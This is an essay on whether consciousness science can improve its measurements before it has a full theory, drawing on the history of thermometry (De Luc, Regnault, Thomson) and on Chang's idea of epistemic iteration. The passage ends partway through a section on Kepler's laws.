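# Can data lead to a theory of consciousness before a full theory exists? Measurement and theory in natural science

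## The question and the terms it needs

Consciousness science is the study of how subjective experience relates to brains, bodies and behaviour. In 1902 an article in *Science* urged biologists to take up the problem, but much of the present field goes back to 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the "neural correlates of consciousness", the brain activity that accompanies experience. Researchers have since gathered many recordings and proposed many theories. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and they see the field as being in "uneasy stasis". No theory is close to general acceptance, which raises the question of whether measurement could improve first and lead to a theory later, as happened in parts of physics.

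Measuring consciousness, however, seems to require the theory already. Suppose a woman drives to work on a familiar route while going over a quarrel in her head. She stops at red lights, stays in her lane, and arrives with almost no memory of the trip. Did she have any visual experience of the road? Schwitzgebel uses a similar case in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* to show that the obvious evidence settles little. Her driving doesn't settle the question, because visual information might steer behaviour without any experience. Her own report is not much better, because forgetting an experience would seem the same to her afterwards as never having had it.

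A brain scan of the driver would help only someone who already knew which brain states are conscious, and the usual way to learn that is to compare brain states with people's reports. This comparison requires trustworthy reports, but deciding which doubtful reports to trust seems to require a theory of which brain states are conscious. Suppose researchers find a brain state that occurs exactly when a person pays close attention to something. They have found a correlate of consciousness if people experience only what they pay close attention to, but they may have found only a correlate of attention if people experience more than that. The researchers can't determine from the recording which is true.

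Schwitzgebel tried to address this problem by collecting better reports. He lent beepers to 21 people, who wore them for three to four hours a day on four days. At each random beep they noted what they had been experiencing just before it, and he interviewed them within 24 hours. Of the 13 people whose reports covered vision, eight reported visual experience in every sample, and the other five reported none in some samples. Four people reported only on touch in the left foot, and they reported tactile experience there in 16%, 18%, 80% and 92% of their samples. Taken at face value, these results favour a middle view, on which experience extends well beyond attention but includes much less than everything that stimulates the senses.

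Schwitzgebel does not take the figures at face value. The sample is small, but he worries more about memory. Participants who remember green trees may be remembering the trees rather than an experience of them, which would inflate the figures. Others may have had experiences that never entered memory, which would deflate them. Giving beepers to more people would not fix either problem. He concludes that a well-justified consensus on a theory of consciousness may be out of reach, though he adds that scientists have often proved such claims wrong.

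The philosopher Ned Block calls this the "methodological puzzle" of consciousness research. It is related to what philosophers of measurement call the coordination problem, which is how to justify the claim that a procedure measures a property when there is no independent way to measure that property.

### What "consciousness" means, and what a full theory would deliver

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase comes from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974), where an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel meant how things are for the organism itself, not a comparison with something else.

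This is less exact than a definition in physics, but Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can yet do better. The concept does not break down into simpler parts, the way "bachelor" breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". Researchers also cannot define consciousness by its function, as they define a heart by its pumping, because they disagree about what its function is, or whether it has one. The remaining option is to define it by examples. Sensations one is attending to, words spoken silently to oneself, deliberate mental images and thrills of emotion are conscious, including in dreams, while immune responses and the earliest stages of visual processing are not. The driver's view of the road has to stay off both lists, because putting it on either would settle by definition a question that people want to investigate.

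Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as how a particular blue looks. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Here, "consciousness" without qualification means phenomenal consciousness. The two may always occur together, but that is a substantive claim and is hard to test. Phillips (2018) points out in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* that evidence that someone is conscious of a thing, such as a verbal report or a deliberate action, is equally evidence that they have cognitive access to it.

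From a full theory of consciousness one could work out, for any system, whether it is conscious, what it experiences, and why. "Any system" covers the absent-minded driver, a newborn, an unresponsive patient, an octopus and a computer. Existing theories are more modest, and four of them recur in the debate:

- According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" broadcasts it widely among them, making it available for memory, planning and speech. In the neural version of the theory, a signal that passes a threshold sets off a sudden surge of mutually reinforcing activity, called ignition, across a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex.
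- According to higher-order theories, seeing a red chair is a conscious state only if the brain also has another state that monitors or represents the seeing. The monitoring state need not itself be conscious, and many versions of the theory place it towards the front of the brain, especially in the prefrontal cortex.
- According to recurrent processing theory, signals that only travel forward from the senses never produce experience, however deep into the brain they get; experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Local loops of this kind, for instance within the visual cortex, are enough, so a person could have an experience without being able to report it or reason with it.
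- Integrated information theory starts from features that its proponents take every experience to have, such as being unified and being one specific way rather than another, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. Its measure, Φ (phi), captures roughly how far the system's causal structure forms a whole that does not reduce to its parts, and any system with the right structure is conscious to some degree, whatever it consists of.

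These theories disagree about how much the driver experienced. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues had proponents set out their commitments side by side. According to the global workspace entry, attention is necessary for consciousness, which suggests that the driver experienced little of the road while her attention was on the quarrel. According to the recurrent processing entry, local loops are sufficient with or without attention, so she may have experienced all of it. The proponents also disagreed about how to identify conscious states and what a theory of consciousness has to provide.

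### Three readings of the question

Whether data can lead to a theory of consciousness "before a full theory exists" depends heavily on what one allows into the "before". There are at least three possibilities:

- Researchers start with no assumptions about consciousness at all, and let the data speak.
- Researchers start with modest working assumptions, for instance that healthy adults can usually tell whether they saw a bright flash, and remain willing to correct them.
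- Researchers arrive at reliable laws connecting brain activity with experience, while nobody can say what experience is or why those laws hold.

No science meets the demand to make no assumptions. Philosophers call the reason theory-ladenness, meaning that what counts as an observation, and what it is evidence for, depends partly on what one already accepts. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised January 2026) illustrates this with a patient's temperature. A recorded number is evidence of fever only if certain claims about how that type of thermometer behaves in those conditions are true, whether or not the nurse ever thought about them. Philosophers of science spent much of the twentieth century looking for observations that don't depend on any theory. Most have given up, but they don't generally regard this as a disaster. The assumptions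 behind a reading do no harm if they are true, and without them the reading would not be about anything in particular.

In consciousness research the assumptions sit closer to the surface. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, observed that nobody has a "consciousness meter", a device to point at a brain and read off its experience. Researchers rely instead on what he called pre-experimental bridging principles, rules for getting from observable facts to facts about experience. The safest and most common rule is that if people say they see something, they are conscious of it. For monkeys, which cannot say anything, experimenters use a looser rule about information being available to control many kinds of response. Chalmers reconstructed the search for neural correlates as an argument in three steps:

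1. Consciousness goes with global availability (the bridging principle).
2. Global availability goes with neural process N (the experimental finding).
3. So consciousness goes with neural process N.

Only the middle step comes from laboratory work. Cleeremans and colleagues describe the early search for correlates as "comparatively theory-free", which is fair if the stress is on "comparatively". In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne argue that this search presupposes a particular model of how consciousness is structured, even if it is neutral about the ultimate nature of consciousness.

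The thermometer is a less helpful precedent here than it first seems, because in consciousness research the disputed assumption is often the very thing under study. In one experiment that Phillips discusses, Vandenbroucke and colleagues showed people a set of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second, then a blank, then the set again, and asked whether one particular rectangle had changed its tilt. When a cue picked out that rectangle during the blank, people performed as though they had stored around ten items. When the cue came only after the second display had appeared, they performed as though they had stored just under six. So the brain briefly holds more than it can keep for later use. Some researchers infer that people also briefly *experience* more than they can report. Phillips replies that the results are also consistent with the extra items being stored unconsciously until a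 cue made them conscious. He makes the same argument against experiments that supposedly favour the other side, and it works just as well there.

The assumptions may still be open to change. Chalmers writes that experiments cannot refine the bridging principles, since there is no independent access to consciousness, but a little later he allows that in practice the principles may change as the research goes along. The central question for anyone who starts from modest assumptions is how much those assumptions can be corrected, and what would lead to the corrections. Thermometry is the usual historical model for this process, and *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science* argues more generally that the field can learn from disciplines that have been through a similar stage.

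### Theory first or measurement first

Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes two strategies for the hard cases, where reports are doubtful or missing. Both start from clear reports by healthy adults, but they differ over what to rely on in the hard cases.

Under the theory-first strategy, researchers test rival theories until one wins, then use the winner to judge the driver, the newborn and the octopus. Mckilliam sees two problems with this. First, the winning theory might not help with the cases that matter. Global workspace theory, for example, is mainly about what makes a human mental state conscious. Information also travels widely through a garden snail's nervous system, and the theory as it stands does not settle whether that amounts to a workspace. Second, there may be no winner. Experiments that could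 separate the theories tend to involve cases where it is unclear whether consciousness is present, and researchers will then reasonably rely on the theory they already prefer. Tests so far have not produced agreement, though Mckilliam grants that more rigorous and more cooperative testing might change this.

In the measurement-first strategy, researchers improve how they detect consciousness step by step. They look for abilities that go along with consciousness in undisputed cases, then use those abilities to assess cases without reports and to identify reports that are wrong. The strategy follows what the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier, imperfect one and corrects it.

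Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses the horizontal axis illustrates Mckilliam's worry about this strategy. One guesses a point, follows the tangent at that point to the axis, takes the point it reaches as the next guess, and repeats. Different reasonable guesses lead to the same crossing if there is only one, but if there are several, the first guess can decide which one is found. Similarly, researchers who begin by trusting reports might home in on the brain's machinery for broadcasting and self-monitoring, while those who begin by trusting performance (someone who guesses correctly about a stimulus must have seen it) might home in on perceptual processing. Each group would find its measurements becoming more coherent and call the result consciousness. The problem is less serious the more researchers agree about where to start. Mckilliam suspects that they agree on reports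 more than it appears, but admits that this is speculative.

### Prediction and the sense of mystery

The remaining possibility is that we could have good laws without an account of what consciousness is. Whether that would be enough depends on what an explanation should do. Many philosophers of science are content with a theory that lets people predict and control a phenomenon. Philosophers of mind have tended to also want the facts about experience to follow logically from the facts about the brain, so that the sense of mystery goes away.

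Mckilliam separates the feeling of understanding from good explanation with the example of a four-year-old who asks why snowflakes have six sides. The correct answer, about the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, doesn't help her understand, while a story about elves who like the number six might satisfy her completely. The feeling of understanding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

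This bears on what Chalmers named the hard problem: even after scientists explain how the brain discriminates, remembers and reports, one can still ask why any of it comes with experience. A theory that predicts experiences perfectly might leave that question unanswered. Mckilliam thinks science can proceed anyway, but that doing so bypasses the philosophers' question without answering it. Chalmers accepts that neuroscience could isolate the basis of consciousness in the brain while the hard problem stays unsolved. His *How can we construct a science of consciousness?* sets out a programme that begins by combining data on brains and behaviour with data on experience, and eventually aims to find principles connecting the two. On the definition above, such principles would still fall short of a full theory if they did not explain why experience occurs.

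The hard problem, whatever its merits, is no objection to looking for laws. The driver's case is a more immediate obstacle, because a law connecting brain states with experiences needs data on both, and there are no data on what she experienced during her trip to work. Mckilliam argues that if researchers cannot find a way to settle cases like hers, their ability to predict and control consciousness will be limited, whether or not anyone ever feels that they understand it.

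## How temperature came to be measured before anyone knew what it was

Physicists once had a similar gap in their data. To find a law relating temperature to anything else, they needed temperature readings, but nobody could show that any thermometer gave the right ones. They still made a lot of progress. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), the physicist William Thomson wrote that thermometry already had "as complete a practical solution of the problem as can be desired", but that its theory was far from satisfactory. He was right about the theory. In the same paper he treated heat as something that passes through a steam engine undiminished and called its conversion into work "probably impossible", a view he abandoned within three years.

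Hasok Chang's 2004 book traces how thermometry got so far ahead of the theory of heat. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces much of the original data.

### The circle in a mercury thermometer

Someone who looks at a mercury thermometer sees the height of a column of mercury and infers a temperature from it. Chang sets out the difficulty with that inference in four steps:

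1. We want to measure a quantity X (temperature).
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y (the volume of the mercury).
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y).
4. To discover or test f by experiment, we would need values of both X and Y, and we only have values of Y.

An instrument maker who divides the tube into equal degrees assumes that f is a straight line, meaning that mercury expands evenly with temperature. Checking this would require plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature. But the real temperature would have to come from a thermometer, whose maker also assumed that its fluid expanded evenly. A good theory of heat could settle the question, but testing the theory requires thermometers. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being "completely stuck" on this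 problem and says the book grew out of trying to get unstuck.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "involving laws"), and it is the most exact form of the coordination problem. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2013) traces the more common name to Ernst Mach, who called the choice of a standard thermometer fluid a "principle of coordination".

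### Three buckets of water

People first judged temperature by touch, and sorting things into hotter and colder this way gave the idea of temperature its original meaning. Experimenters then built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a fluid rose when things felt warmer and sank when they felt colder. Thermoscopes had no numbers, so they could show that soup was hotter than bath water, but not by how much, or whether that difference was bigger than the one between the bath water and snow.

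At first the only reason to trust a thermoscope was that its readings mostly matched what people felt. Yet people soon began to trust the thermoscope over their own sense of touch when the two disagreed. This seems incoherent, because if touch is unreliable, then an instrument trusted only for agreeing with touch is apparently unreliable too.

An old demonstration with three buckets shows why the correction is justified. A person puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, waits a while, and then moves both into lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the hand from the hot water and warm to the other. If both sensations were accurate, the same water would be cold and warm at once, but a thermoscope placed in it settles at one level.

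The correction relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has at most one definite value in a given situation. An evenly stirred body of water, for example, has only one temperature at a time. Chang regards the principle as a condition that people place on anything they count as real. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it, and he allows that such conditions could turn out to be false. But anyone who accepts the principle can conclude, without a thermoscope, that the sensation in at least one hand is misleading.

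A single reading isn't enough to make the thermoscope a better guide than touch, because a thermoscope with a blocked tube would also give one, staying at the same level in every bucket. The blocked thermoscope fails because it gets easy cases wrong, such as snow and soup, where nobody doubts what they feel. Chang's "principle of respect" requires a new standard to agree with the old one well enough overall, but allows it to contradict the old one in particular cases. We can therefore trust the thermoscope because it agrees with touch in the clear cases, and use it to correct touch where sensations conflict. Some researchers hope to correct reports of experience in a similar way.

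Physiologists later explained why people misjudge the temperature of water by hand. Christensen (2014), in *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics*, describes how Ernst Heinrich Weber argued in 1846 that, unlike a thermometer, the body registers changes from a "zero point", which is the temperature of the skin itself. On this account, each hand was working properly and responding to the difference between skin and water, which people had mistaken for the temperature of the water.

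### Finding something that always has the same temperature

To put numbers on a thermoscope, a maker needs at least two marks that correspond to the same temperatures on every instrument. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, without reference to anyone else's. Among the many common standards proposed, the NYU notes list the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

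A thermoscope is good enough to test these candidates. If the fluid rises to the same level whenever the instrument is put in boiling water, boiling water is a plausible fixed point. The test requires only that the fluid return to the same level at the same temperature, not that it expand evenly as it warms.

The boiling point of water was hard to fix. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best instruments gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure was part of the cause, so the committee specified a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. How hard the water boiled also mattered. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan authority on thermometers, found that water warmed by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a violent boil.

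De Luc suspected that dissolved air was causing water to bubble before it truly boiled, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, keeping it in his hand while he ate, read, wrote and saw his friends. The purified water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that the vessel also affected the boiling point. Water boiled at 100.000°C in metal and 101.232°C in glass, but adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to the same temperature as in metal. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200°C.

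Henry Cavendish's remedy was to keep the thermometer out of the water and expose it only to the steam. De Luc reasonably but wrongly objected that steam could hardly be steadier in temperature than the water it came from. In 1842 François Marcet heated water to over 105°C and found that the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C.

The steadiness of the steam point also turned out to depend on luck. In the early 1880s John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without condensing. The steam point had looked fixed because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Similarly, ordinary water boils near 100°C because it contains dissolved air and sits in slightly rough or dirty vessels. Investigators were still arguing in the 1870s about why water boils when it does, a century after Cavendish had shown instrument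 makers how to get a steady mark from boiling water. Chang concludes that modest regularities like this one can survive large changes in higher-level theories. By his account, people defended these regularities by removing the causes of variation they could remove, correcting for those they could measure, and ignoring the small remainder in the hope that it would go away.

### Thermometers that agree at both ends and nowhere else

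With two fixed points, a maker can mark the level in melting ice as 0, mark the level in steam as 100, and divide the distance between them into a hundred equal parts. Each instrument made in this way is correct at 0 and 100 by construction. Chang gives the readings of three such thermometers, filled with different liquids and placed together in the same surroundings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
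|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury has covered half the distance between the marks, the alcohol has covered 44% of it and the water about a quarter. Which temperature changes count as equal also depends on the liquid. If an oven warms from 25 to 50 on the mercury thermometer and then from 50 to 75, the two steps are equal by mercury, but they are 22 and 26 degrees by alcohol, and 21 and 31 by water. A law such as "equal amounts of heat produce equal rises in temperature" could therefore be true with one liquid and false with the other two.

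By the principle of single value, at most one column can be right. The table does not show which, and more careful workmanship would not remove the differences, because they come from the liquids.

De Luc thought he could find out by mixing water. If one mixes a mass *m*₁ of water at temperature *T*₁ with a mass *m*₂ at *T*₂ and no heat escapes, the mixture should have the temperature

*T* = (*m*₁*T*₁ + *m*₂*T*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

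De Luc used a scale on which ice melts at 0 and water boils at 80, so equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should give 40. In this mixture his mercury thermometer read 38.6, while a thermometer filled with olive oil read 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. He varied the proportions to cover the whole scale, and the mercury reading was never more than 1.4 degrees from the calculated temperature. He wrote that "certainly nature gave us this mineral" for making thermometers.

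This was an advance because the temperatures in the formula do not depend on any property of mercury. They do depend on the assumption that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether it starts out cold or hot. Checking this would require measuring the heat needed to go from 10 to 11 degrees and from 70 to 71, which takes a thermometer already known to have equal degrees. De Luc's reasoning was therefore still circular, though it now relied on an assumption about water instead of one about mercury.

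John Dalton argued that a mixture of hot and cold water must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, because the water shrinks slightly on mixing, which lowers its capacity to hold caloric (the fluid that many people then identified with heat). René-Just Haüy, starting from a different version of the caloric theory, argued that the mixture must be colder. If it was colder by the right amount, mercury might be perfect, but if Dalton was right, mercury was worse than De Luc thought. Neither critic could show that he was right, because neither could measure the amount of caloric in anything.

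Other theorists preferred gases, and in 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace produced a derivation to support that choice. He took the pressure of a gas to be proportional to ρ²*c*² and its temperature to ρ*c*², where ρ is its density and *c* is the free caloric in each molecule. Pressure is then proportional to ρ times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas grows in exact proportion to its temperature. This is very nearly true of air. But caloric does not exist, and Laplace had no independent way to check his premises.

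### Regnault's more modest test

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, asked whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other, rather than trying to find out which fluid expands evenly. If mercury thermometers give the true temperature, two of them in the same place must at least give the same reading. This requirement, which Chang calls comparability, follows from the principle of single value and needs hardly any theory of heat.

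Mercury thermometers did not meet it. A mercury thermometer works by the difference between the expansion of the mercury and that of the glass around it, and different glasses expand differently. Regnault compared instruments made with several kinds of glass, which all agreed at 0 and 100:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
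| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, the readings of the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. "The temperature according to mercury" has no single value there, so it cannot be the true temperature.

Regnault then varied the air thermometers, which show temperature by the pressure of trapped air. He filled one to a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at 0°C and another to 583 mm, so they held air at quite different densities. Between 0 and about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. From then on, he used only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100°C.

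To correct for the air in the thin connecting tubes of his instruments, Regnault measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was about to discredit. Chang thinks this did no harm because the tubes held little air and stayed close to the temperatures at which mercury and air thermometers agree. Besides, the test was whether the final readings matched, however Regnault had arrived at them.

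Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer, as it did with mercury at high temperatures, but it can't show that the remaining type is correct. If we relabelled every air thermometer, replacing each reading *t* with *t*²/100, the fixed points would stay at 0 and 100, and 50 would become 25. Any two instruments that agreed exactly before would still agree exactly. At most one of the two scales can represent equal steps of temperature by equal numbers. Comparability gives no reason to prefer either one, so Regnault never showed that air expands evenly.

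The test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, either because none passed or because several passed but disagreed with each other. Regnault came close to the second outcome when he compared air with sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide), which read almost 3 degrees lower than air by 320°C. Most of the other gases he tried stayed close to air, and Thomson noted that the exceptions were close to condensing.

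Mach later concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" means nothing until people choose a standard fluid. Tal replies that this misdescribes the choice. People settled on air because detailed experiments had shown that its results were more reproducible, and settling on mercury for high temperatures would have meant accepting contradictions. Tal's reply seems right but incomplete, since the relabelling example suggests that Mach had a point about what the experiments left undecided.

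### Thomson's absolute scale

Thomson admired Regnault's work but still called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". It depended on a particular substance, and he wanted a definition that did not. He based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. Carnot had argued that when a given amount of heat passes from a hot body to a cold one through a perfect engine, the work obtained depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson proposed to define the degree so that one unit of heat descending by one degree would yield the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

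Thomson used Regnault's steam data to compare his new scale with that of the air thermometer. The two agree at 0 and 100 by definition, but 50 on the air thermometer became 53.3 on the new scale, and 200 became 180.4, according to the NYU notes. Saslow (2020) describes this first scale as a logarithmic function of the temperature of an ideal gas. It had no lowest temperature, and "infinite cold" on it corresponded to about −273 on the air scale, the point at which air would shrink to nothing.

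Carnot had assumed that all the heat that enters an engine comes out again at the cold end. James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that some of it turns into work, so the theory behind the scale had to change. In 1854 Thomson offered a new definition. For a perfect engine that takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂,

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

Suppose such an engine takes in 100 units of heat at the steam point, gives out 73.2 at the ice point, and turns the other 26.8 into work. The two temperatures are then in the ratio 100 to 73.2. If they are also 100 degrees apart, the ice point must be about 273 degrees above zero and the steam point about 373.

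Thomson called this formula "more convenient" because it fitted very closely with the air thermometer, counted from the point where the pressure of air would vanish. Joule's work did not force him to choose it. This is the principle of respect again, applied to a definition. Thomson was adjusting his definition to suit an instrument, whereas Thomas Kuhn held that in physics good measurement generally follows theory.

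Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson needed something real that would behave in the same way. An ideal gas would do if it turned all the heat it absorbed into work as it expanded at a steady temperature. Let *t* be the temperature on the gas scale, measured from the point where the pressure would be zero, so that pressure times volume equals *ct* for some constant *c*. When the gas expands from volume *v*₀ to *v*₁ at a steady temperature, it does work *W* = *ct* ln(*v*₁/*v*₀). A small rise d*t* in the temperature therefore adds *W* d*t*/*t* to the work. The 1854 definition implies that the same rise, written as d*T* in absolute temperature, adds *JQ* d*T*/*T*, where *Q* is the heat absorbed and *J* converts units of heat into units of work. If *W* = *JQ*, then d*t*/*t* = d*T*/*T*, and a gas thermometer measures absolute temperature exactly.

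Real gases don't quite meet the condition, and Joule and Thomson found a way to measure the deviation. They forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, while a real gas usually comes out slightly cooler. They used this cooling to calculate a correction, which was tiny for air. At 40 degrees on the absolute scale (counted from the ice point), the air thermometer reads 40.04, and at 300 it reads 299.59. Regnault had chosen the air thermometer before anyone had defined the absolute scale, and its readings turned out to be within about half a degree of that scale.

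Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which looks like the old circle again. The difference is that here one can see the circle closing in on an answer. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the behaviour of a real gas as *pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*, where *R* is a constant and φ is the departure from an ideal gas. For air they used

φ = 0.001173 (*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is standard pressure and *T*₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ one already needs *T*, so one puts in the uncorrected air reading, uses the result to correct the thermometer, and repeats with the corrected reading. Near the ice point φ is only about a tenth of one per cent. If the first reading is wrong by a whole degree, φ changes by about one part in ninety, and this alters the calculated temperature by less than four thousandths of a degree. The next round starts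 from that much smaller error.

Joule and Thomson stopped after one round of corrections. Chang thinks that, strictly, they should have confirmed that the corrections keep shrinking for every gas, since an absolute scale must not depend on which gas is in the thermometer.

### Epistemic iteration, and whether agreement is enough

Chang generalises from this history to a process he calls epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier, imperfect one. Each new stage is meant to better achieve certain epistemic goals, such as precision or consistency.

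The NYU notes distinguish two kinds of improvement. Enrichment keeps the old system and adds to it, as when thermoscopes were given numbers. In self-correction, people use a system to discover that part of it is wrong. Chang's example is using his glasses to see the scratches on them. Daniel Fahrenheit attempted an experiment that shows how such a correction can proceed. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel would have to start at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, resetting the vessel to that reading, and repeating until the error is small enough.

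Instruments can agree and still be wrong, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Tal notes that inaccurate measurements may share a bias and so converge on the wrong value. The instruments may even be measuring different things. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) give the example of stacks of identical blocks. A balance and a ruler give results that rise together in a perfectly straight line, though the balance measures mass and the ruler measures height.

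The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics rejected his scale in favour of others, such as one based on how long a hot object takes to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang says that each of these other scales was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

Chang replies that truth, even if it is the ultimate aim of science, is no use as a criterion. Nobody can compare a reading with the true temperature, because the only access to it is through another reading. Progress therefore has to mean improvement in qualities people can check, such as accuracy (in the sense of close agreement), scope, simplicity and the ability to predict new phenomena. In the podcast interview, he says that researchers need not pretend to be converging on absolute truth. For him, convergence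 means stability, and researchers can build on a stable result.

This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof before work can start. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the ruler and the balance, because both are stable and someone who had confused mass with height could still base a good deal of further work on them. Some of the best evidence in thermometry is stronger than bare agreement because it comes from instruments that work in different ways. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and got about −40°C from all of them. There is no obvious reason why a bias in the expansion of alcohol would also appear in the voltage of a thermocouple.

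Tal's account of measurement makes this more systematic by distinguishing an instrument's indication, such as the height of a column or the position of a pointer, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model, a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings interact. Calibrating a thermometer means working out, within such a model, which indications correspond to which temperatures, and the same indication can yield a different outcome under a different model. For example, if a model of Regnault's mercury thermometers leaves out the expansion of the glass, a good indication yields a wrong temperature.

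According to the encyclopedia entry, model-based accounts require measurement outcomes to meet two conditions. The outcomes should be consistent across different instruments, environments and models, which gives people reason to attribute the result to the object rather than to the apparatus. The models' assumptions should also fit with background theory and other well-supported beliefs about the quantity, which helps check that people are measuring the intended thing. The balance and the ruler don't meet both conditions. Anyone who knows a little about mass will think of replacing the wooden blocks with lead ones of the same size, which changes the balance readings but not the heights. On this view, accuracy depends on how narrow a range of values one can reasonably attribute to the object, given the evidence and background knowledge, so it doesn't require access to true values.

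By these standards, air thermometers in 1847 did well on consistency but only moderately on fit with theory, since the available theories of heat were poor. Still, nobody seriously disputed that steam is hotter than ice, that hot things left alone cool down, or that one body of water has one temperature. These modest beliefs were enough to make it reasonable to say that Regnault's instruments, whose readings agreed, were measuring "temperature". Joule and Thomson achieved a closer fit with theory in the 1850s.

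*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) examines economic games that some researchers treat as "social thermometers" for generosity or fairness. Jiménez-Buedo points out that nobody can yet know whether work with these games will converge on anything stable, whereas we know that thermometry did. Tal has similar doubts about well-being questionnaires, where people disagree, partly on ethical grounds, about what the questions should cover. Chang accepts that iteration can also fail, as it did for alchemists, who built on one another's work for centuries without finding a way to make gold.

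## Laws found in data before anyone could explain them

Good thermometers gave physicists reliable numbers, but they still had to find laws in those numbers, and it is not obvious that anyone can do this without already knowing roughly what produces them. Carnap (1966) called laws "empirical" if they are about things that people can observe directly or measure by fairly simple techniques, such as the laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Two other empirical laws, Kepler's third law of planetary motion and Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen, went unexplained for 68 and 28 years respectively.

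### Kepler's planets

Johannes Kepler worked from the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had measured the positions of planets without a telescope, often to within a minute or two of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Kepler published two laws in 1609 and a third in 1619:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
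3. The square of a planet's period *T* is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, *a*.

The third law is easy to check if we measure periods in years and distances from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's, because *T*² should then equal *a*³. By modern figures, Mars takes 1.8808 years to orbit the Sun at 1.5237 times the Earth's distance, so *T*² and *a*³ both come to 3.54. Jupiter takes 11.862 years at 5.2029 times the Earth's distance, so *T*² is 140.7 and *a*³ is 140.8, a close but not exact match.

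Kepler relied on several assumptions when he analysed these data. He accepted Copernicus's view that the planets circle the Sun, and without it he could not have stated the third law, since the older Earth-centred astronomy did not fix the relative distances of the planets. He also believed that a force from the Sun drove the planets round, so he measured their distances from the Sun itself, whereas Copernicus had used the centre of the Earth's orbit. Finally, he trusted Brahe's measurements. His best model with a circular orbit for Mars differed from Brahe's observations by up to eight minutes of arc, and he gave it up because he did not believe that Brahe could have made errors that large.

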